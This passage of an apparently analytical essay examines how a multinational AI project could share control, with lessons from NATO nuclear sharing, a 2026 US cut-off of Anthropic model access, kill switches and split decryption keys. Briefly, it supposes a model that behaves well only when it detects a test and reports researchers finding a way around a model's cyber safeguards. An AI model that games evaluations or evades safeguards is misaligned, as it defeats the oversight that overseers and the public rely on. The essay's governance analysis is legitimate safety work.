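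| Beyond 60 days | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Fewer than one in a thousand harmless systems would never resume, and the rest would lose about 11 days on average. Under a permanent halt right, the coalition would lose 61 per cent of harmless systems permanently. The rising requirement also makes foreign pressure harder, since a rival would have to influence three governments to extend a halt beyond two weeks and five to extend it beyond 60 days.

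The time limit is a problem if the danger takes longer to understand than the halt lasts. A government might suspect that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and need three months to confirm this. To extend the halt, it would have to persuade two others on suspicion alone. The scheme is also vulnerable to shared mistakes, since a government that is right when all the others have been misled would get only a 14-day halt.

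Requiring the halting member to give reasons would help the others decide whether to renew the halt. Such a rule wouldn't have restrained Turkey, which gave reasons throughout and could keep its veto whether or not anyone believed them. The requirement is useful only when other members' votes decide what happens next. Even then, a government may have learned of the danger from an intelligence source it cannot reveal, so the coalition would need a small group of experts with security clearances to examine the evidence in private.

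Another approach is to require the project to get new approval each time a system reaches a new level of capability. Work stops automatically at that point and resumes only if six of the nine members agree. Four worried members can then prevent the next step without any of them having to start a halt, so a rival or an impatient ally would find it harder to single one out. This works well with a six-vote threshold, under which a harmless project would have about an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly stopped at some point over ten checkpoints. If approval had to be unanimous, only 15 per cent of harmless projects would get past the second checkpoint.

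Checkpoints don't help with a danger that appears between two of them, and the project's own staff would probably measure when a system had reached one. Expiring halts cover different failures than checkpoints do, so a coalition would do well to have both.

Forethought's nine-state plan has parts of such a system. If the technology allows it, decrypting the model's weights would need the agreement of six of the nine founders. The plan is much less detailed on halting. Pausing isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US could decide it alone. But the leaders of all nine founders would have access to the kill switches, and Forethought doesn't say whether a leader may use one because an AI system looks unsafe.

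It also doesn't say who may switch the computers back on. Restarting isn't on the list of major decisions, so it would apparently be an ordinary one. If the Dutch prime minister stopped a training run on Monday morning, the US could vote to resume it that afternoon. The other founders could fix this by adding a clause to the treaty that makes a halt last 14 days unless six of the nine founders agree to lift it sooner.

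## Shared keys: the Multilateral Force and NATO's nuclear weapons

NATO has spent almost seventy years trying to share control of nuclear weapons that mostly belong to one member, the US. By 1960 the US kept thousands of them in Europe. NATO planned to use them early in a war because it expected the Soviet army to overwhelm its conventional forces, but only the US president could release them. The allies had fewer doubts about this arrangement while the Soviet Union could barely hit back at the US. In October 1957, however, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed that its rockets would soon be able to reach American cities. According to Ford's *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Europeans kept asking whether the US would risk an American city to save a European one.

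The US worried that allies with such doubts would build their own bombs. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more countries would join the four nuclear powers within ten years. West Germany caused the most concern. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that a shared NATO fleet was partly meant to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own weapons.

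### A fleet with mixed crews

According to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, the US told NATO's council on 16 December 1960 that it intended to create this fleet, the Multilateral Force, and left the details for later. Kennedy's officials at first favoured submarines but switched to surface ships in February 1963. Italy's representative at NATO, Alessandrini (1963), explained why in *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF*. Several nationalities would find it hard to work together in a cramped submarine, Congress would object to foreigners aboard nuclear submarines, and submarines cost too much. By the US estimate, eight Polaris submarines would have cost $1.8 billion and 25 surface ships slightly more, but the submarines would have carried 128 missiles (16 each) and the ships 200.

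Alessandrini attached the US outline of a founding treaty. The 25 ships would carry 200 Polaris A-3 missiles, and the participating countries would jointly own and direct the force. No country could pay more than 40 per cent of the cost or supply more than 40 per cent of any ship's crew. This cap did not apply to votes, although Intelsat later capped votes at the same figure. A board with one governor from each country would choose a director general and a commander.

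The terms for leaving favoured the US. A country that withdrew in the first fifteen years could not claim any of the property. If the force broke up, each country would take back whatever it had supplied, so the US would recover the missiles and warheads.

Eight countries joined the talks in Paris: the US, the UK, West Germany, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Germans pushed hardest for a quick agreement. Britain, Greece and Turkey wanted crews and bases to count towards their share of the cost. Alessandrini admitted that after about ten meetings he still did not know what the British wanted, and suspected that they didn't either. He also worried that active small countries would prevent the formation of a small controlling group, which Italy hoped to join.

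The US offered a warship for testing mixed crews, with the American share of the crew falling to 40 per cent over about a year and a half. Rusk wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and the UK had agreed to take part and Belgium had declined. The White House approved the trial on 20 January 1964. The navy used a guided-missile destroyer, which it renamed USS Claude V. Ricketts that year after the admiral who had explained the plan to the allies. The trial could test whether sailors from several countries could run a ship together, but not how their governments would agree to fire Polaris missiles, because the destroyer carried none.

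### Who could fire

At a White House meeting in February 1963, Kennedy doubted that the fleet could attract the allies unless the US gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for doing so, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that giving it up would amount to admitting that European interests differed from American ones. His envoy Livingston Merchant suggested a rule of unanimity, which would have given every member a veto, although Merchant described it as everybody giving up the veto.

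The US outline proposed requiring either unanimity or the agreement of a named group that had to include the US. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records that the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, told President Johnson in December that he foresaw at least three vetoes. The US and Britain would each have one as suppliers, and the non-nuclear members would decide among themselves how to use the third. Healey added that the Germans might have their own veto for the sake of equality.

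These rules could do little about the allies' original doubt, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the Soviet Union attacks Germany. The US has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to fire, each of the other seven countries has a 90 per cent chance, and they all decide independently.

| Rule | Whose agreement the fleet needs | Chance that it fires |
|---|---|---|
| US decides | The US | 50% |
| Three vetoes | The US, the UK and four of the other six | 44% |
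| Named group | The US, the UK, Germany and Italy, for example | 36% |
| Unanimity | All eight | 24% |
| Majority | Any five | 99% |

If the US has a veto, the fleet cannot be more likely to fire than the US is to agree, and each further veto makes firing less likely. Only the majority rule would let the fleet fire without US agreement. The physicist Szilard's *Draft policy statement on a multilateral nuclear force* (1964) also criticised the plan for leaving the US with a veto.

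Walt Rostow, a State Department official at Kennedy's meeting, gave the best reply. He said the Germans trusted the US more than they trusted the British, French or Italians, and wanted an arrangement that would tie the US to Europe. On this view, the fleet might have made the US more willing to fight, and so raised its 50 per cent chance of agreeing. That could have justified the three-veto rule but not unanimity, because even if the US were certain to agree, the other seven would all agree only 48 per cent of the time.

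The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, feared that West Germany would first join under unanimity and then work to replace it with majority rule, which would remove the US veto. Nobody in Washington was offering majority voting, but the US outline gave him some reason for concern because it left the initial voting formula open to later review.

Germany and others might also have gained control through the "European clause", under which a united Europe could one day take over the force. Johnson's version, set out in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), required US consent for any firing. The members could reconsider the charter if the major European nations achieved full political unity, with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use. But any revision had to be unanimous, so the US could have blocked a change that removed its veto.

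US officials also drafted an assurance to Moscow that the clause would not increase the number of independent decision-makers with nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Draft Position Paper*. A united Europe could have met this condition by replacing Britain or France as a nuclear power. The US later took the same position on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and told its allies that a new European federation could inherit a member's nuclear status, as *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* explains.

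### Why the fleet never sailed

In late 1964, Britain's new Labour government proposed a different plan, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. It would have combined most of Britain's nuclear bombers and its planned Polaris submarines with at least as many US submarines, a mixed-crew element for the other allies, and anything France chose to add. The German politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that one imaginary fleet had torpedoed another. According to Alberque, Johnson realised that whatever suited the Germans would be unacceptable to the British, and the reverse.

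France opposed the Multilateral Force because it would strengthen US leadership and draw West Germany away from Paris. The Soviet Union opposed it because of Germany. In Moscow in the summer of 1964, a few months before he became British prime minister, Harold Wilson told the Soviets that the force would put German fingers on the safety catch, not the trigger, according to the National Security Archive's record of his later talks with Johnson. In December, however, Gromyko told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow would treat any version of the force as a hostile act. Rusk told the French foreign minister that he would think the same in the Russians' place if he did not know how the arrangements would really work, according to a record published by the National Security Archive.

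According to Alberque, Johnson ordered US officials on 17 December 1964 not to press any ally for a binding agreement, and leaked the guidance to the press. Supporters of the Multilateral Force in the State Department carried on anyway. In an interview held by the LBJ Library (2025), John Leddy, who ran the department's European bureau, recalled that the plan ended around December 1965. He also recalled that the US disarmament agency had always opposed the plan, fearing it would make a nonproliferation treaty difficult or impossible.

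According to a US paper in the National Security Archive, the US eventually concluded that the fleet had too little allied support and that getting a treaty without the fleet was better than getting neither. US and Soviet negotiators worked out the treaty's language on sharing weapons in New York in September 1966. Alberque argues that they deliberately wrote it to allow NATO's existing arrangements. Russia has disputed this since 2014, and the Russian PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025) says only that the Soviet Union "allegedly" accepted the arrangements.

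The allies' failure to agree on who could fire the missiles made the other problems harder. Giving the Germans more control would have made the fleet more attractive to them, but also more alarming to Moscow, London and Paris. Giving them less would have left them paying up to 40 per cent of the cost of a fleet that did little to ease their doubts about the US. None of the rival formulas for control avoided this trade-off.

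### Two keys on one missile

While governments argued about the fleet, British crews were already working with a simpler form of shared control. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. They had a dual key, an arrangement in which two parties must each act before anyone can use the weapon. A launch would have taken four steps:

1. The British and US governments agreed to use the missiles.
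2. Each sent an order to its own officer at the launch site.
3. The RAF officer turned a key to start the countdown of about 15 minutes, during which the crew raised and fuelled the missile.
4. A US Air Force officer turned a second key to arm the warhead.

A nuclear attack with a Thor missile required an RAF officer to launch the missile and an American officer to arm its warhead. Britain could therefore stop a Thor launch but could not carry out a nuclear attack with the missile on its own, though it had its own bombs and aircraft for that purpose.

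An ally could veto only the use of weapons for which it held a key. The US could still have attacked the Soviet Union with its own bombers and submarines, and Soviet retaliation might have hit Britain anyway.

Italy and Turkey had a similar arrangement for American Jupiter missiles. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove the Jupiters from Turkey, without first asking the Turkish government. Turkey could have used its key to prevent a launch, but the key gave it no power to stop the missiles' removal.

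US control also had weaknesses. By about 1966 NATO had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons, according to Unredacted (2013), and the US was legally their custodian. But allied aircraft stood ready for take-off with American bombs attached, and sometimes little more than a sentry kept the allied pilots from leaving with them. The host countries' control was also weak. Italy had a formal veto over the use of the Jupiters, but in an emergency NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, could in practice have used them without Italy's consent.

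In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without the right code, and later models disable the bomb after several wrong attempts. Only the US has the codes, so the locks physically enforce the US veto but not the host country's. Healey raised this distinction in 1964 when he asked whether the vetoes over the shared fleet should be physical as well as legal.

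The US still keeps B61 bombs under this system in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*. American personnel guard them in peacetime. In a war, the US president could release the bombs, American personnel would unlock them, and allied pilots could fly them to their targets. Belgium could not use a bomb that the president had not released, but it could refuse to let its pilots take off, and the bombs at its base would then stay there unless the US sent its own aircraft.

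### A voice without a vote

NATO also tried to give its members some influence over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Athens in May 1962, ministers agreed on guidelines that linked consultation to the time available. There would be hardly any chance to consult if the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, but there would probably be time if it launched a full-scale conventional attack. In a smaller attack that conventional forces could not hold, the council would have to discuss nuclear weapons before anyone used them. The guidelines did not require the US to accept the result of that discussion.

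In mid-1965, with plans for the fleet stalled, McNamara proposed a committee of defence ministers to plan for nuclear war together. Ten ministers first met in November. A smaller working group of the US, the UK, Germany, Italy and Turkey met in Washington in February 1966 and discussed the Soviet threat, the forces available and the likely results of a nuclear war. By April its work plan included targeting. In December NATO made the arrangement permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group, according to the State Department's *Introduction*. Every NATO member except France now belongs to it.

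The group gave Germany real influence over plans. In 1969 NATO adopted guidelines for the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons that British and German officials had drafted. Many of those weapons would have exploded in Germany, so this influence mattered a great deal to the Germans. They also wanted a say in decisions during a crisis, and in March 1968 Johnson approved special arrangements for consulting them.

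NATO's stated policy today is that a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval as well as the president's authorisation. Because NATO decides by consensus, every member has a formal veto, but it would work only if the president chose to respect it. The president has legal authority over US weapons and holds the only codes, so an ally that objected could only withhold its own aircraft and bases.

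The US offered this much because West Germany could plausibly have built a bomb. A say in nuclear decisions was part of what West Germany got in return for not building one. In an AI coalition, a member that could never build a frontier model by itself would have less to offer in return for a similar say.

### The debate in 2026

The old doubts had returned by March 2025, when Europeans feared that the US might even withdraw its nuclear weapons from the continent, according to Wired-Gov's *France should join NATO’s nuclear sharing arrangements to strengthen European deterrence* (2025). Three months later, *Europe’s Nuclear Alternatives* (Sinovets and Vicente, 2025) listed three options for Europe: a larger role for France's weapons, a joint British and French guarantee, and a European multilateral nuclear force within NATO. The third would raise the same question as the fleet of the 1960s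 about who decides whether to fire, but there would be no US veto to settle it.

Governments have so far pursued the French option. On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", which *Macron’s Nuclear Gamble* (2026) describes as a break with four decades of French practice. France and Germany set up a nuclear panel that month, apparently with quiet support from the Trump administration (Höller 2026, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*). By July a German air base at Nörvenich had temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French Rafale jet (Höller 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*). German troops were due to join a French nuclear exercise in 2026 for the first time (RUSI, *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*).

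The French president alone would still decide whether to fire French nuclear weapons, as the US president does with American ones. Germany is gaining access to French planning and exercises, as it did earlier with the United States.

Analysts disagree more about whether the French offer can last than about its value. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the offer as valuable but dependent on NATO's existing arrangements, and calls for foundations that could survive a change of government. France elects a new president in 2027. Stokes (2026) warns in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* that poor coordination with NATO could send Moscow mixed signals and cause friction over bases. Felstead (2026) reported in *Strategic shift* that NATO prepared in October for Steadfast Noon, its annual nuclear exercise. Later that month, Ellison and Tielemans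 (2026) argued in *Europeanising NATO* that Europe has the weapons it needs but no common centre for managing its nuclear relationship with Russia.

### What a key can protect

In NATO the owner of the weapon has always kept the final decision, and most allies have settled for the power to refuse and a place in the discussion. Members of an AI coalition should probably expect the same terms from whoever brings the strongest models. Forethought's nine-state plan is more ambitious. It would let six of the nine founders unlock the project's AI, and they could do so without the US unless the treaty requires the US to be one of the six. Kennedy and Johnson refused to let allies fire 200 missiles without US consent, even though the US had thousands of other weapons.

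NATO's bargain would also protect members less well if the shared system were an AI model. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, so an ally that can refuse to launch has most of the protection it wants from that weapon. An AI system is useful only while it is running, and it may handle millions of requests a day, too many for governments to approve each one. They would have to approve whole categories of use and trust the operator to stay within them.

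Everybody would also know if a nuclear weapon had exploded, but if one member used the joint project's AI to plan a cyberattack or to design a better model for itself, the others might not find out for months. A dual key for AI would therefore need a way to check what the system is doing after both parties have turned their keys.

The Multilateral Force's rule that each supplier would take back its property would be of little use for AI, because a departing member could return the weights and keep a copy.

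For the same reason, a member's key controls only the copies that need it. Britain could block the launch of a Thor missile, and the US could not have replaced it within minutes. But if the Netherlands refused to run a model in its data centre, the US could start the same model in Texas that afternoon.

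## What the host state controls

A council of member states can vote to run a model, but the people who run it will be in a particular country, and that country's government can stop them or give them other orders. The underlying problem is that no contract can cover everything that might happen, so somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the power to decide those cases residual control rights, and argued that whoever owns the asset has them. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for 2,000 copies of a book, the book sells out, and the contract doesn't mention reprints. If the printer owns the press, the publisher has to bargain for more copies, and the printer is in a much stronger position than if the publisher owned it.

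People who expect to be in the publisher's position invest less. Canada would hesitate to pay for a data centre in Texas if the US could demand better terms once the building was finished. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). In their model, no more than one party should have a veto over the use of an asset, because each veto holder can demand a larger share of the gains, which discourages everyone else from investing. This is an argument against sharing control of a data centre. But coalition members would want vetoes mainly to prevent misuse, and might accept a less productive data centre in return.

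The theory also assumes that courts will enforce whatever the contract does cover. A host state runs the courts and the police, so it may be able to override even the explicit terms. Forethought's draft treaty makes the project the legal owner of its models, but the US government could still cut the electricity to a data centre in Texas, refuse a visa to a Korean engineer, or give orders to the American company the project had hired.

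Export licences extend this power beyond the host's borders, because US export rules still apply to American goods after a foreign buyer imports them. Leicht's project leaves the US out, and he would spread its staff over several cities, partly to avoid depending on one jurisdiction. But he would fill its data centres with chips from Nvidia, an American company, so the US could still make the chips hard to buy or maintain.

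### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

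The order was a Commerce Department letter, which Bloomberg later published. It required a licence for foreign access and exempted US citizens and lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It therefore covered both a bank clerk in Frankfurt and a British researcher in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order exempted.

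| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody, apart from any exceptions for early users |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed US organisations and their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public | Listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same software flaws.

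The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had often used such private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but none had been as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. According to Harvard Law Review, it is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question over the internet is an export, since the user never sees the model's weights. One company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so these legal doubts did not help the allies during the cut-off.

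The EU obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A few early users apparently kept their access, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it could no longer join the programme (Techzine, *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*). When the US partly restored access on 26 June, it chose more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026).

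Anthropic got the controls lifted by satisfying the US government. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises US agencies early access to the company's most capable models, with staff and computing power for their tests. It makes no similar promise to an allied government. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that in September the company left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing before the model's release, while giving access to similar US organisations. Nobody has confirmed the reason, and the institute had tested an OpenAI model only a week earlier, so the exclusion is weak evidence of a deliberate US policy.

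In June, the US needed only a letter to an AI company to cut off the rest of the world within hours. The allies were customers, with no treaty to protect them. Members of a joint project could write a rule against such orders into their treaty. But Forethought's plan would hire a company such as Anthropic to build and run the AI. Unless the treaty dealt with export licences, a similar letter could stop British and Dutch staff from working on a model that their governments partly owned.

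### What the G7 discussed

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, officials from several countries talked with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a way around the restrictions. Under the plan, the US would give advanced models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

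President Macron argued that sharing was in the US interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Commission President von der Leyen appealed to the two sides' "complementary strengths" (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, instead said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

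At a closed lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to Constantin (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum where countries would draw up the rules. A coalition that writes standards would be much looser than a joint project, because its members would not own a model or vote on its release.

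Bitter (2026) describes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* how the leaders agreed to share data and evaluations of AI models and to work towards common ways of assessing them. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models on the economy. Macron (2026) said in his closing remarks, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, that ministers would meet in September to finalise a platform for cooperation among democracies. But the leaders made no binding commitment on access, and none of the nine statements they adopted was devoted to it.

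Access as a trusted partner would be valuable to a European bank trying to protect its systems, but the US would decide who counted as trusted and could reverse its decision. Nine days later, Lutnick used the same phrase to mean the listed US organisations, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

### Data centres abroad and kill switches

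Forethought thinks the US might try to seize full control after the project has built AGI, and proposes several physical protections. Half of the computing power would be in the US and the other half in one or more of the other founding countries. If the US took over its half, the other half would still be outside the US.

If the coalition split, the American half of the joint project's computing power would be more useful than the half elsewhere, because the US government could also call on the country's commercial data centres. Suppose the US still had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, as it did in 2025, and the project used 20 per cent, split equally between the US and other countries. After a split, the US government could call on the full 75 per cent. The other founders would have the project's remaining 10 per cent and whatever they could find in the other 15 per cent,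 which would include China's computing power.

Control of the foreign half also depends on who runs it. If an American cloud company operated a data centre in Rotterdam, the US could give orders to the company, and the Dutch government could give orders to the company's staff on site. A Dutch company would be harder for Washington to control. The split would protect the Netherlands more than it would protect New Zealand, which might have no data centre and would have to trust two hosts instead of one.

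Forethought leaves unclear whether any one of the nine leaders with access to the kill switches could use them alone. The switches are meant for a US takeover, but if six of the nine leaders had to agree, the US and any three allies could keep the computers running after one. If one leader were enough, the US could not prevent a shutdown by winning over allies, but a hostile government would need to steal only one leader's codes to shut the computers down. If it had a 2 per cent chance of stealing each leader's codes in a given year, it would have a 17 per cent chance of getting at least one set.

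A shutdown switch also has to work against a host that doesn't want it used. US guards could keep a foreign official out of a building in Texas, and engineers could disconnect the cable that carries a shutdown signal from abroad. The founders could make obstruction harder by designing the computers to run only while they keep receiving new approvals. Cutting the cable would then stop the computers. The host might eventually rebuild the machines to work without approvals, but the other members would probably have some warning. Neither design would help if the host had already copied the weights to a data centre outside the project.

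### Dividing the key to the weights

Forethought's remaining protection is the six-of-nine rule for decrypting the weights. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to divide a secret so that it takes a set number of holders together to recover it. A large model's weights take up so much storage that the project would encrypt them with a short key and divide only the key.

The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. If the randomly chosen slope is 3, the three people receive the remainders when 7 + 3x is divided by 11 for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5.

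- The first two can work out that the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 when only remainders count. The secret is then 10 − 3 = 7.
- The first person alone learns nothing. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, there is exactly one slope that would have given that person a 10.

For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with six unknown numbers:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

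Here s is the key, the other five numbers are random, and the remainders come from division by a very large prime number. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six shares determine the curve and therefore the key. If the first six founders combine theirs, for instance, the key is the remainder of

6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6).

Five founders together still cannot rule out any possible key, however much computing power they have. This makes the six-vote threshold much harder to evade than a treaty clause, because no court or police force has to enforce it. If three founders lost their shares, the others could still recover the key.

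The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, and 28 of those don't include the US. If the US insisted that no group be able to decrypt the weights without it, the project could encrypt them twice. The US would hold one key, and the other eight founders would divide the second so that any five could recover it. This would match how the voting rule in the main text of Forethought's plan would work at the start, when a major decision would need the US and five others.

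Divided keys control who can open a stored copy of the weights. But a model has to run on somebody's machines to answer questions, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy it or keep it running. The same is true during training, before there is a finished model to lock away. Divided keys therefore suit a model that the founders have decided to hold back. Once six of them have released a model to a data centre in Texas, they depend on the host state again.

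### Immunities and fighter jets

International organisations usually protect themselves from their hosts by treaty. CERN, which straddles the border between Switzerland and France, signed such agreements with them in 1955 and 1965. Its premises and archives are inviolable, so the police need its consent to enter. It is largely immune from lawsuits, and its staff have immunity for their official acts.

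These agreements have worked well, but neither host has had much reason to break them. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so Switzerland would gain little by seizing the laboratory, and doing so would damage Geneva's reputation as a home for international organisations. The United Nations has had more trouble with the US, which agreed in 1947 not to obstruct people travelling to the UN's headquarters on official business. In 1988 the US refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The UN's lawyers considered this a breach. The Assembly moved its meeting to Geneva so that he could speak, but a joint project could not move a data centre in the same way.

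Immunity would also not protect the project from the kind of order that the US issued in June. An AI project with CERN's privileges could keep the police out of its own offices, but a contractor such as Anthropic or OpenAI, as a US company, would still have to obey US law. The founders could extend the immunity to contractors, or have the project employ its own staff and run its own computers. CERN employs its own staff, but no international organisation has trained a frontier model, so doing the work in-house would probably delay the project.

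The F-35 fighter jet is a closer comparison, because it is a military technology that one member dominates. Eight countries joined the US in developing it. In March 2025, when Europeans worried that the US could disable their jets remotely, the programme's office denied that a kill switch existed. The US would hardly need one, because the aircraft rely on American software updates, a shared supply of spare parts and data files that help them recognise enemy radars. An ally that lost this support could keep flying for a while, but its jets would become less reliable and easier to shoot down.

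Turkey, one of the eight, formally took delivery of its first F-35s in 2018, but they stayed in the US, where Turkish pilots were training. In July 2019 the US expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. The jets never left, and the US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for Turkey. Turkey had broken no programme rule against buying Russian missiles, but the US considered the purchase a danger to the jet's secrets. It could act on that view because it had the aircraft, even though Turkey formally owned them.

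A coalition member that used an AI model over the internet would be in a worse position than an F-35 owner, because the host could cut off its access within hours. If the member had its own copy of the weights, it would be better off than the F-35 owner. The copy would keep working, although it would fall behind as the host released newer models.

### How long the host needs its partners

The host also depends on its partners for money, researchers, chips and the machines that make chips. If the US, as host, seized the project, it could lose all of these, so it might keep its promises even without a kill switch.

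The F-35 programme gives some idea of how strong this restraint is. The US expelled Turkey even though Turkish companies made more than 900 of the jet's parts and the Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on finding new suppliers. The Pentagon had hoped to replace the Turkish suppliers by March 2020, but it still needed their parts and extended their contracts into 2022.

An AI project would depend more heavily on its partners, at least at first. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders would pay for 15 per cent of the project, or $150 billion of such a run, and later investors would pay up to $230 billion. But the US would need this money mainly before the data centres are built, and could run them afterwards without further payment from Canada.

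The need for foreign talent may restrain the US for longer. Rozenshtein points out that strict controls on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's problems, and would make it hard for US companies to recruit abroad. This gives foreign researchers some influence while people still do the research. If AI systems take over most of that work, the US will need foreign researchers much less.

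The host's most durable dependence on its partners is probably for chipmaking machines, because a competitor to the Dutch company ASML would need years to catch up. If the Netherlands stopped exports, the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. The shortage would mostly affect later generations of chips, although factories would also lose ASML's maintenance. The partners' best response may therefore take a year or more to harm a host that can cut off their access within hours.

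Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly AI develops. If it changes the economy over decades, as electricity did, the US will keep needing new machines and will have good reason to treat its suppliers well. If the decisive period lasts only a few months, the US could get through it with the chips it already has.

In June, the need for customers seems to have mattered more than any of these supplies. Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick solution because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry, as Macron also argued. This concern may help explain why the cut-off lasted only 19 days. But the US still imposed it without consulting the allies and let American organisations back in first.

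The partners have the most leverage over the US before they hand over their contributions. A Dutch government that takes the danger of a US takeover seriously should therefore want the foreign data centres running, the switches tested and the keys divided before it pays its share. If it pays first, it will be asking for these protections when the US no longer needs its money.

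## Urgent decisions and the powers of an executive

A host state can cut off an AI system within hours because only one government has to give the order. Nine governments deciding together need longer, because they must first consult their ministers, their lawyers and each other. When a decision can't wait that long, nobody will act in time unless the members let somebody act for them. In a joint project that would be the executive, meaning the director and senior staff who run the system every day.

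### What six weeks of consultation costs

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model picks the experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out. A model's efficiency is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it rises by about 38 per cent during a six-week consultation. The doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, which would put the rise between 21 and 76 per cent.

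The loss is much smaller by another measure from the same tests. The quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, which is a rise of about 7 per cent in six weeks.

Both figures come from eight tasks that each ran on a single chip and had quick, clear scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be sure of that result. The figures also don't measure danger. A deployed model stays the same while ministers discuss it, unless somebody updates it, but the best model a rival could build keeps improving. The 38 per cent is therefore at most a rough guide to how much ground the coalition might lose by waiting.

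Over three days, the same trend gives a rise of only 2 per cent. Technical progress is therefore a reason to avoid consultations that last for weeks, but not to skip a vote that takes three days. The case for acting within hours depends on harm that is already happening. Suppose a deployed model handles ten million tasks a day and does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. There will be about four dangerous incidents if the executive stops it after an hour, and 300 if the council takes three days to stop it.

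### Handing over the decision

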